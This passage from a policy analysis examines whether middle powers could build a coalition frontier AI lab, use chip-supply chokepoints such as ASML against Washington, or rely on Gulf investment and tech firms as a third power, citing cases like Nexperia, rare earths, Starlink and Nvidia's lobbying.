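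Hiring has a similar time limit. Leicht wants to recruit former employees of the American labs partly for what they know, including unpublished techniques. He calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage". But the labs are limiting how much of their work each researcher can see, so later recruits will know less. Recruits would also have to give up shares in companies that could become far more valuable. Money can solve some of these problems. Meta has abundant compute and data and has reportedly offered researchers enormous pay packages, yet Abecassis and colleagues themselves note that it has struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it has too few leading researchers.

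The $3 billion for coding agents is the smallest item in the budget, and access to them would be among the easiest things for the project to lose. These agents already do much of the work inside American labs. A new lab would have to rent them from the companies it hoped to compete with, and according to Leicht, Anthropic has already limited the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier AI. Leicht thinks another developer might sell access if it doubted the project would succeed. Otherwise, the project could start with Chinese open-weight models, which would slow its progress, and switch to its own agents once it had built them.

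The last difficulty is paying for new models after the first one succeeds. A frontier model stays at the frontier for perhaps three months, and American labs fund the next one from sales. The coalition would sell first to governments and firms that need high security, then probably encourage other companies to buy its models. But European AI products have sold poorly even at home. Tan and colleagues report that in mid-2025 ChatGPT had about 80 percent of the world market for consumer chatbots, while Mistral's Le Chat had under 4 percent in France. Mistral does better with business customers, and a model as good as the best would be easier to sell than any Mistral has had so far. Still, Leicht thinks a successful AI business is even harder to build than a frontier model. He told 80,000 Hours that governments should think of the project as they do an aircraft carrier, which nobody expects to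 make a profit.

### Tens of billions or hundreds of billions

Abecassis and colleagues expect the necessary infrastructure to cost tens of billions of dollars, not hundreds. Much of the difference arises because they count only one leading training run and one leading computing cluster. They project that such a run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that such a cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They started with estimates for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 models and assumed that costs would keep growing at past rates of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters.

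Besides its main training run, a frontier lab does many experiments that fail, trains models further afterwards, and uses large amounts of compute on its own coding agents. Leicht budgets for all of this over four years, along with staff, buyouts and politics. Excluding the main purchase of chips for the project's own data centres, the budget comes to $211 billion, ten times the cost of the 2028 cluster.

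The two plans also assume very different amounts of hardware. Leicht's chips cost $92,000 to $100,000 each, including the data centre. At that price, $20.6 billion would buy a little over 200,000 chips, far fewer than Leicht's 3 million. Even if the cluster's chips cost half as much, because the projection leaves out the building, the number would be about 400,000. Leicht therefore thinks a serious competitor needs many times more compute, in addition to any difference in price.

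Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that a lab may do several such runs a year and that others expect much higher costs than they project. Anthropic's chief executive anticipated training runs of $5 to $10 billion by 2026, compared with $1.1 billion on their trend. They also say that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significant investment beyond the capacity now planned.

Their lower estimate depends partly on a belief that a partnership could spend more cleverly. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models cost less but, they say, performed "below but comparable to" the frontier. These examples support a lower price for a good model but don't show that anyone can lead at that price. Leicht's rough figure is the better guide if the goal is parity with the best American labs. Tens of billions might be enough for a useful model somewhat behind the frontier, but that would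 not give members the independence that both proposals are meant to secure.

### Why Leicht doubts it will happen

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he does not expect anyone to carry out the plan. He can't imagine a finance ministry volunteering its share of $500 billion for a speculative project with no clear buyer for the result. He also thinks governments notice the need for such moves months too late, after the price has gone up. He still prefers deals for access to American models, but would change his mind if political leaders became willing to pay for the plan and Washington either blocked those deals or restricted chips even for allied data centres.

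Replying on Substack in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj worries that this amounts to a case for doing nothing and proposes an intermediate step. Middle powers would first form a coalition to bargain for access, using the parts and resources American AI companies need as leverage, and keep the $500 billion project as a fallback. Either plan could fail if the United States got members to leave one at a time, but the bargaining coalition would cost far less to try. If it held together, governments would already have a working alliance to build the lab.

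This order is sensible only if delay is cheap, and Leicht estimates that a year of negotiation would add $200 billion or more to the cost of the fallback. The two steps also conflict. Leicht's project needs the same supply threats to keep American chips coming, so a coalition that had promised steady supplies in return for access would have to break that promise to protect its own lab. The reply's strongest point is that nobody has tested whether such a coalition can form, and it would be reckless to find out with $500 billion already committed.

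### What governments had done by December 2026

No government has committed to anything on the scale Leicht describes, but on 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a joint lab, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in Paris with the European Commission's support. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a historic effort to advance European research on sovereign AI.

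Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the first phase is to mobilise over €1 billion in resources, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the American chipmaker AMD and the German group Schwarz. The private contribution combines money, computing time and engineering help, and the founders haven't said how much cash the lab will receive. The seven states are considering adding 100 million hours of processor time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running nonstop, or 0.4 percent of the number in Leicht's plan.

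EFAI's structure resembles the one Abecassis and colleagues proposed. A consortium of states would own a non-profit lab, which would choose its own researchers and projects, and other countries could join. EFAI is expected to begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

Its research programme is closer to ECFR's club. The founders want to explore models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science, partly in the hope of a breakthrough beyond today's language models. That could pay off, and €1 billion is a reasonable sum to spend on the attempt. But Tan and colleagues think this kind of research body is unlikely to affect the market, because it has no product to sell.

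The Commission has a separate project to build a large model. In June it chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to develop an open model that works in all 24 official EU languages and has more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside an AI system. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that the Commission calls it a frontier model. A model's quality also depends on its training data and compute, so size alone doesn't make it a frontier model.

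WAM's *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) describes a larger planned fund, the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, with a target of €50 billion. The fund is also meant for quantum computing and other critical technologies, but even if the EU raised the full amount and spent it only on AI, it would cover little more than a tenth of Leicht's budget. Nineteen EU states have also designed a joint AI project under the EU's state-aid rules, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun*. The project ranges from computing to industrial applications and does not aim to train one leading model.

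European totals of this kind can overstate new investment. Warso (2026), in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, breaks down the €200 billion that the EU announced in February 2025. About €50 billion came largely from existing programmes, and the other €150 billion was a conditional pledge by private investors, some of whom might have invested anyway.

All of EFAI's founding states are in the EU. The nearest thing to an offer from outside the EU came from Canada, whose AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI in a London speech in October (Chatham House, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, 2026).

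## The view that suppliers of chips, money and energy can bargain

A country that sells something the leading AI powers depend on might get what it wants without building a frontier lab. On this view, suppliers should bargain by threatening to withhold chips, chipmaking machines, money or electricity. They could ask for access to the best models, steady chip sales, or limits on what the leading powers do with their AI. Forethought proposes a trade in which US allies keep supplying chips and Washington keeps giving them access to frontier AI. If Washington refused, the allies would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that few politicians would consider this today.

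### How trade networks become weapons

Most of these proposals draw on the theory in Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). They describe the world economy as a set of networks, in which ties connect nodes such as banks or internet exchanges. New nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many ties, partly because a service becomes more useful as more people join it. Over time a few nodes become hubs that hold most of the ties, and the others have little reason to leave a hub unless many leave together.

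Companies build these hubs to save money, but a government with authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. The government can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

The main example is SWIFT, the system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. SWIFT is based near Brussels, so the United States needs its European allies' agreement to cut a country off. The US government can collect information from American internet companies without asking any ally, but it has no domestic institutions for ordering those companies to exclude another country.

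To use this kind of power, a government needs both jurisdiction over a hub and the legal means to give it orders. If several states share the hubs, they have to act together. Farrell and Newman thought that only the United States, the EU, increasingly China and perhaps a few others could benefit from this power, and that everyone else could at most cause disruption. They also excluded commodities that have many sellers and need no shared network, which include much of what investors and energy producers offer.

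More recent writers set stricter tests. Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that a country needs a near monopoly, not just the lead in a market. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, draws three conditions from interviews with former US and Dutch officials. The supplier must control something the leading power can't easily replace. Losing it must hurt the leading power more than withholding it hurts the supplier. And the supplier must be able to withstand retaliation, including in unrelated areas such as finance and defence, for as long as the dispute matters.

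### Who controls each step of making an AI chip

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a lithography machine. The wafer is coated with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens where the light lands. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches the silicon underneath and repeats the process. Shorter wavelengths print smaller features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and suit older and mid-range chips, while the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light of 13.5 nanometres.

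ASML's monopoly on EUV machines depends on other companies that are almost as hard to replace. The machines' light comes from a source built by ASML's American subsidiary Cymer, in which a laser from the German company Trumpf hits tiny droplets of tin. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine directs it through a vacuum with mirrors that only Zeiss, another German company, can make. Dataquest's *Who really controls chip supply* relays an analysis by the market researcher Yole Group, which finds that such suppliers often determine how fast toolmakers can deliver.

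The finished wafers then become processors, which need high-bandwidth memory stacked close beside them to supply data quickly enough. MacroPolo lists only three makers of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The research site ForcedAlpha (2026) estimates South Korea's share, and Closelooknet (2026), an anonymous market-analysis site, estimates Japan's share of several materials.

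| Step | Who controls it | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | over 85% | Fishman |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Dylan |
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% | Dylan |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% | MacroPolo |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | about 79% | ForcedAlpha |
| Photoresist processing | Japanese companies | 90–96% | Closelooknet |
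| Blank masks for EUV | Japanese companies | 85–91% | Closelooknet |
| Silicon wafers | Japanese companies | 50–53% | Closelooknet |
| Rare-earth refining | China | about 90% | Fishman |

Nvidia's 85 percent is its share of the chip market. Its share of installed compute is lower, because installed compute includes chips that companies such as Google design for themselves. The Japanese and South Korean figures are rough, but the general pattern is clear. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59.

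The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan each have a chokepoint by Fishman's standard. Japan has one in photoresist but not in wafers. South Korea narrowly misses the standard because Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory, although Micron could not quickly replace its two larger competitors when supply is already tight.

### What a cut-off would do, and when

If European governments stopped ASML from delivering EUV machines to the factories that make chips for American companies, those factories could not expand. They would keep making chips on the machines they already have, and data centres would keep running. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Parallel's *Semiconductors Market Research Report*, and Dylan puts current output at about 70 a year. A new machine takes months to install and a wafer takes months to process, so the chip shortage might appear only after a year or so.

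If sales stopped growing, the shortfall in compute could grow quickly, because the compute sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months. The world would have about a fifth less compute than expected after nine months, and over two-fifths less after eighteen. The actual shortfall would be smaller, since better chip designs would still get more compute out of the same machines.

Withdrawing maintenance would go further because it would affect machines that factories already own. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that yields (the share of usable chips on each wafer) at Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped servicing their DUV machines. EUV machines are more delicate and would probably be affected sooner. ASML stations engineers alongside its machines, and some repairs require skills that people learn only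 through practice.

A buyer that expects a cut-off can prepare for it. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. Factories that serve American companies have had much less reason to stockpile.

Withholding memory or chemicals would have an effect sooner than withholding machines, because factories use up memory and chemicals with every batch. A company with no high-bandwidth memory can't finish an AI processor, however many lithography machines its supplier has. Photoresist also deteriorates in storage, so nobody can stockpile years of it. South Korea and Japan could therefore apply pressure fastest. Europe's lithography machines would give it the slowest form of pressure, but they are also the hardest of these supplies to replace.

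Using such a weapon also encourages the target to find another source. The Bennett School (2026) notes that South Korea built up its own producers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019. Replacing ASML would take far longer. Developing EUV cost tens of billions of dollars, and the most commonly mentioned alternative, Canon's method of stamping circuits onto the wafer, still has problems with stamps wearing out.

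### Why the threat might fail

American export law reaches many machines built abroad. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product falls under US controls if American content makes up more than a set share of its value, and Washington can lower that share to zero for particular goods. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) goes further and covers foreign goods made with American technology or software. Washington has claimed this kind of reach before, as in the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline.

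ASML is very exposed to these rules. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, its light sources come from San Diego, and some of its measuring tools come from San Jose. The chips inside its machines depend on American design software. TSMC and the South Korean memory makers also use American tools.

This exposure gives Washington more power to stop ASML from selling to China than to make it supply American customers. Washington can use the FDPR to forbid a sale, but not to force ASML to deliver a machine. It could retaliate by cutting off Cymer's light sources, but that would stop production of the machines it wanted. Either side could halt EUV production, but restarting it would require both. Dylan describes a Dutch cut-off as mutually assured destruction at best.

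The outcome would then depend on what else each side could do. The United States could retaliate through finance, trade or security, and most of the relevant suppliers rely on it for defence. Bargaining would be hardest for Taiwan, because it would be threatening the country whose help it would most need if China attacked. One of Dylan's interviewees doubted that the Dutch would win a series of retaliations.

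A cut-off would also hurt the supplier. ASML spent €16 billion on its suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. It would lose most of its best customers under a ban on deliveries for American-designed chips, so the Dutch government would have to compensate the company or let the country's most valuable industry shrink. China could buy some of the spare machines, but that would recreate the security problem in a worse form.

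### Leicht's coercion shield

In the most developed plan for using supplier power, Leicht tries to avoid these problems by asking for very little. The plan, called the "coercion shield", is meant to protect the $500 billion coalition lab from a US ban on chip sales. If Washington banned the sales, members would restrict exports of EUV machines and raw materials, and of memory chips if East Asian countries had joined. They would take no action while the sales continued.

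Leicht thinks this threat is more promising than the usual talk about ASML because the whole coalition would agree to it in advance. It would also be aimed at Nvidia, which has influence in Washington and would have nothing to sell without foreign machines and memory. American officials would only have to tolerate a competitor they probably considered far behind, without changing any domestic policy. Leicht expects them to prefer that to risking their own supply chain.

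A threat meant to preserve the status quo is easier to believe and accept than one meant to win a concession, and it gives the United States less reason to escalate. These are advantages over Forethought's proposal, in which allies would threaten to supply a military rival and the United States would have good reason to treat this as a betrayal.

The coalition's weakness is its likely membership. Without Japan and South Korea, which Leicht expects to join late if at all, the founding members would control lithography and optics but not TSMC, the memory makers or Japan's chemicals. That would leave them with only the slowest form of retaliation. A US ban would stop the lab's expansion almost immediately, while the retaliation might take a year to reduce American chip supplies. Retaliating would also hurt TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix before Nvidia, harming the countries the coalition most wanted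 to recruit.

Leicht calls the plan "a highly risky bet" because it uses up some of the coalition's best leverage to protect one project. Members could no longer trade the same machines for access to American models. The protection would also weaken as the lab approached the frontier, because American officials might then decide that stopping it was worth a year of chip shortages.

Timing also complicates the broader claim that chokepoints matter most when the stakes are highest. In a scenario that Winter-Levy and two colleagues call "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and there is a large frontier premium, meaning that the best models are much better than the cheap or open alternatives. Washington then has strong reasons to restrict access, and suppliers need something to offer in return. But if AI advanced far enough within a year to change the balance of power, an embargo on new machines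 would come too late. Suppliers would have to make the deal while the leaders still expected to need several more generations of chips.

### The Dutch limits on ASML's sales to China

The Netherlands has been restricting ASML's exports since 2019, but always against China and at Washington's request. Washington first asked it to stop the sale of a single EUV machine to a Chinese customer. According to the commentator amuse in *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, the machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale itself. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo therefore took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. The export licence lapsed and ASML never shipped the machine.

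Chinese factories turned to DUV machines, and Washington asked for limits on those too. It restricted American chipmaking tools in October 2022 and reached an unpublished deal with the Dutch government on Dutch tools in January 2023. That June, the Netherlands imposed licensing on ASML's best DUV machines but let some deliveries continue. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. After American complaints, the Dutch government revoked several licences in January 2024. Washington had meanwhile lowered the de minimis threshold to zero for somewhat older DUV models, and the Netherlands adopted matching controls in September 2024.

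Dylan is not convinced that this was successful Dutch bargaining. The evidence for that reading is that Washington restricted its own toolmakers first, which one senior official called a "down payment", and that ASML gained months of profitable sales. But the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the United States would not have imposed the 2022 controls unless it thought they would work. Former US officials said they could have used the FDPR from the start and mostly held back to protect the alliance, and none of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

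That is damaging evidence, since ASML is about the best chokepoint a middle power could have. However, officials have a motive to remember that nobody constrained them, and the Dutch never made an explicit threat. The interviews show that the Dutch did little to frighten Washington merely by having ASML, but they don't show what would happen if several governments openly made the supply of its machines conditional on a demand being met.

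The controls did affect the race. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports that Chinese factories making advanced chips on DUV machines get yields of about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80. These factories still supply Huawei's AI processors. By one estimate, China has 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as in late 2023. Without the Dutch ban on EUV sales, China would probably have far more compute than it does. So the Netherlands has helped shift the balance between the United States and China, but mostly in the direction Washington chose.

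In 2026 the American demand grew. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April, would cover most of the remaining DUV machines and end the servicing of those already in China. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules under the Senate version and 240 under the House version. After that, Washington would extend its own jurisdiction over their machines.

ASML's finance chief said that a full servicing ban could reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales are at risk. It adds that new Chinese decrees threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey both US and Chinese law.

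The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that the White House told European officials the bill was Congress's idea. The EU's trade commissioner reportedly asked ministers to be discreet, to avoid a backlash in Washington. The bill still moved closer to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

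A government that felt able to use ASML against Washington would have had good reason to do so, because the bill threatens ASML itself. As far as is known, Europe has instead objected and lobbied.

### Nexperia and China's rare earths

The Nexperia dispute of 2025 shows how a government can misjudge which step of a supply chain matters. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and appliances. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a 1952 emergency law that let it block decisions by the company's management. The government wanted to stop what it saw as a transfer of technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court also suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

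On 4 October China banned exports of finished parts from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The Dutch had secured the headquarters and the European factories, but about 70 percent of the chips from those factories went to China for packaging. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. China began to allow exports for civilian use after Trump and Xi met on 30 October. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the court's suspension of the chief executive stayed in place.

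Nexperia makes no AI chips, and carmakers could eventually approve substitutes for its products. Even so, a shortage of parts worth a few cents each was enough to turn the dispute into a crisis within weeks. Washington and Beijing arranged much of the solution, as part of a larger deal about something else.

That deal mainly concerned rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. At the end of September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. China wanted relief from such controls. On 9 October it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of the value. Applications involving advanced chips, or AI with possible military uses, would be reviewed case by case. The rules closely resembled the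 American ones that apply to ASML.

Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff and new limits on software exports. Three weeks later the two presidents agreed to de-escalate. China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States cut a tariff by ten percentage points and, as amuse notes, suspended its new rule on affiliates for a year.

This is the clearest recent case of a supply threat that changed US policy on technology. China met all of Dylan's conditions. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and it loses little by withholding them, while foreign carmakers and arms manufacturers can't do without them. Its economy is large enough to survive heavy tariffs for a while. It also doesn't rely on the United States for protection. A middle power with an equally good monopoly would still lack the last two advantages.

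The EU could come closest if its members acted as one. EUISS's *Tech War 2.0* (2025) recommends that they pool their economic resources to deter Chinese coercion, and warns that Europe will otherwise face worse. It also recommends that Europe ensure Washington doesn't sacrifice European technology companies disproportionately. An economy of that size could absorb retaliation that the Netherlands could not, although the EU would still depend on the United States for much of its defence.

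### What investors can withhold

The Gulf states offer money, land and electricity. In 2024 Abu Dhabi set up MGX, an AI investment company that has since invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. MGX was also one of the first four investors in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for data centres in the United States, and joined BlackRock, Nvidia and Microsoft in buying the data-centre company Aligned for $40 billion. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and AI products. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026.

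These sums are modest for the industry, though large for an investor. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, across many sectors. Even if all of it went to AI, that would be $140 billion a year, about a fifth of what five American companies may spend in 2026. Money also has many suppliers, which is why Farrell and Newman's theory applies poorly to it. Payment systems do have hubs, but the Gulf states don't control them.

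An investor can refuse to join the next funding round, but it can't take back money that a company has already spent on chips. Minority shareholders have little say over who may use a model. Investors have the most influence over a developer that is losing money at a time when other investors are nervous. A refusal to invest would have little effect on Google, which can pay for data centres out of its profits.

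Forethought suggests that middle powers buy large stakes in AI companies once the companies go public, in return for guaranteed access. The guarantee could help if a company wanted to raise prices or favour other customers. It would help much less if the US government ordered the company to cut off foreigners, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, because the company could not then legally honour the guarantee.

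### What hosts can withhold

Gulf governments have more to bargain with as hosts of data centres, because American developers need electricity soon and new power connections in the United States can take years. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. The UAE also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

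The machines need American export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s if they met strict security and reporting requirements. At the ratio of chips to power in Leicht's budget, Stargate UAE's 1 gigawatt would run about 550,000 chips of that generation, so G42's initial licence would fill only about 6 percent of the site. Releasing chips in stages lets Washington check how a host behaves before approving more.

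The host of such a site controls the land and electricity and could physically shut it down, but the American operator controls the software and models, and Washington controls the supply of replacement chips. In mining and oil, a host government's bargaining position usually improves once a foreign company has sunk its money into a project, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain. The pattern is weaker for data centres because the equipment itself becomes obsolete. A government that seized a cluster would have powerful machines for a few years, but it would get no licensed replacements and probably no more foreign tenants.

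Switching off the power would hurt an operator more if it had nowhere else to run its work. One gigawatt is a lot for a single developer, but American companies have far more elsewhere. By cutting power, a host could cause expensive delays and force customers onto other sites, but it would lose income and put its future licences at risk. The host has the most bargaining power before construction, when it can still choose its partners and ask for a share of the computing power or guaranteed access to models. Such a deal may be worth a lot to the host, but it also adds to American capacity.

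The Gulf states also try to keep China available as an alternative. G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in 2024, so the UAE has given up much of that option. Saudi Arabia has kept more of it. In September 2026 HUMAIN (2026) announced humain-m3, an Arabic model that it commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax, and offered it to developers and businesses through its HUMAIN Node platform. MiniMax made the model by training its own M3 further on more than a trillion tokens, or fragments, of Arabic text. HUMAIN reports that humain-m3 had the highest average score of the leading models it tested on seven Arabic benchmarks.

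Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the MiniMax deal as deepening Saudi ties with China while the kingdom pursues large American partnerships. Chinese state media welcomed the deal. In Global Times' *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (2026), the technology analyst Chen Jing presents it as a shift from selling finished products to exporting the foundations that other countries build on.

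Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, goes further in Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, claiming that the company will own its entire stack and be "completely independent". Owning equipment is a weak guarantee of independence if Humain needs an American licence to replace it. Open weights give it some security because nobody can withdraw a model it has already downloaded, but MiniMax could stop releasing new ones.

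This makes the threat to turn to China stronger for models than for chips. American developers know that Humain can add a Chinese model to its platform in months. For hardware on a comparable scale, Humain would have to rely mainly on Huawei, which produces a small fraction of the AI compute Nvidia does and has a large home market to supply first.

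## The view that private firms are a third power

Private companies own most of the world's AI chips and train nearly all of its leading models. Some writers therefore think the technology industry is already a third power in the race. If they are right, the US and Chinese governments have to bargain with a few firms that have their own aims and the means to pursue them.

### Bremmer's argument and its revision

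The political scientist Ian Bremmer, who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, calls such a world "technopolar". He made the case in a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Technopolar Moment". In a passage quoted in World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World*, he wrote that states had been the main actors in world affairs for nearly 400 years, but that companies such as Amazon, Meta and Alibaba were starting to rival them.

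Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) gives two reasons for seeing technology companies as a third power. They run the digital space where people spend more and more of their lives, so they decide much of what people see and hear. They also supply the cloud services, payment systems and communications that modern economies need. Eurasia Group concludes that competition between states and technology companies may shape the balance of power as much as competition between the United States and China. It also thinks effective AI regulation will require giving the big firms a formal role in writing the rules.

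Bremmer's 2021 essay sorted firms by what they wanted. Globalists want to sell everywhere and stay out of politics, while national champions side with their home government. Techno-utopians, such as Elon Musk, hope that technology will make governments matter less. Bremmer revised the argument in 2025 in "The Technopolar Paradox", also in *Foreign Affairs*. He still thinks the largest firms have enormous power, but he argues that the US-China rivalry has left little room for globalists and that some techno-utopians now try to capture the state instead of escaping it. He now worries that corporate and state power will fuse.

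The revision matters a lot here because a big firm could be a third side in the race in the 2021 version but is closer to a part of one side in the 2025 version, though it may steer the rest of that side.

Critics reply that states still control law, territory and force, as Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, argued against Bremmer in *Foreign Policy* in 2021. Technology companies have no armies or police, and their staff, offices and servers are all in some state's territory. A government can tax a company, ban its sales or arrest its managers. Bremmer's defenders can answer that a government would often hurt itself by doing so, because it depends on what the company runs.

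Both sides can cite real cases, partly because a firm's "power" can mean owning something a government needs, lobbying for a change in policy, or refusing a government's request.

### Owning what a government needs

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, is the best example of power that comes from ownership. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for help. Musk announced within hours that the service was active in Ukraine, and the army soon relied on it to communicate at the front and control drones.

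In September 2022, Ukraine wanted Starlink coverage near Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. Musk refused because he thought SpaceX would become complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk originally said that he had switched off existing coverage during the attack, but Isaacson later corrected this to say that Musk had declined to switch coverage on. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk did order a shutdown in late September 2022, which cut off Ukrainian troops advancing in the Kherson region. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

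Even if the milder account is true, a private citizen decided how far a country at war could use its main communications system. No other company could have provided Ukraine with a comparable service at the time. This is strong evidence that a firm can have power over a foreign government.

Starlink is weaker evidence that a firm has power over its own government. Musk said in 2023 that he would have switched on the coverage near Crimea if the American president had ordered it. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had bought Starlink service for Ukraine, which made the arrangement less dependent on Musk's goodwill. By February 2025 the American government seemed to be using Starlink to put pressure on Ukraine. Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off the service if Ukraine rejected a minerals deal. Musk denied the report.

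A year later SpaceX used the same control in Ukraine's favour. In February 2026 it worked with the Ukrainian defence ministry to limit service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which cut off Russian units using smuggled terminals.

Few AI developers have something like Starlink's power. A customer that loses access to one frontier model can usually switch to another within days, although the replacement may be worse and may come from another American company. A developer would have that power only if its model could do important things that no other model could.

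### Lobbying to change policy

Nvidia's attempts to keep selling to China show how much lobbying can achieve. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the 2023 US export rules, but in April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips it could no longer sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in public and in private that the controls were failing. In his view they gave the Chinese market to Huawei and encouraged Chinese developers to build on Chinese hardware.

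Huang met Trump in July 2025, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Trump made a larger reversal in December, when he allowed sales of the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20 for some AI work. Congress meanwhile dropped the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had fought. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones.

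| Date | What Washington did | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | |
| July 2025 | Promised H20 licences | Summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 |
| August–September 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Discouraged H20 purchases and told big firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip |
| December 2025 | Announced H200 sales in return for 25% | |
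| January 2026 | Set rules for H200 licences, including outside testing and a cap on volume | Held up H200 imports, then reportedly let a few large firms buy some |

Nvidia got much of what it asked for, but it is unclear how much its lobbying contributed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to allow H20 sales to a deal with China over magnets. Some of Trump's advisers already believed that the United States should keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and the government wanted a share of the revenue. The administration therefore had its own reasons to allow the sales, and Huang probably gave it a better argument for doing so. Even so, Trump continued to withhold Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

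Beijing then took away much of what Nvidia had gained. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025. In February 2026 the company said it had so far earned nothing from the small amounts of H200s that Washington had approved for Chinese customers. Huang said in March that orders had arrived and that Nvidia was restarting production.

Washington still favored exports in June 2026, when Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had served briefly in the Trump administration, said its position was that America should sell advanced AI chips to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). But Congress can undo what a company wins from a president, and by early December 2026 Eastland reported that Congress was moving closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia.

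Lobbying over chip exports could shift the balance between the two countries more directly than anything else a firm might do. China's main shortage is of advanced chips, and Nvidia helped persuade Washington to offer China more of them. But Nvidia succeeded by changing its own government's policy, and it needed that government's permission for every sale.

### Refusing a government's request

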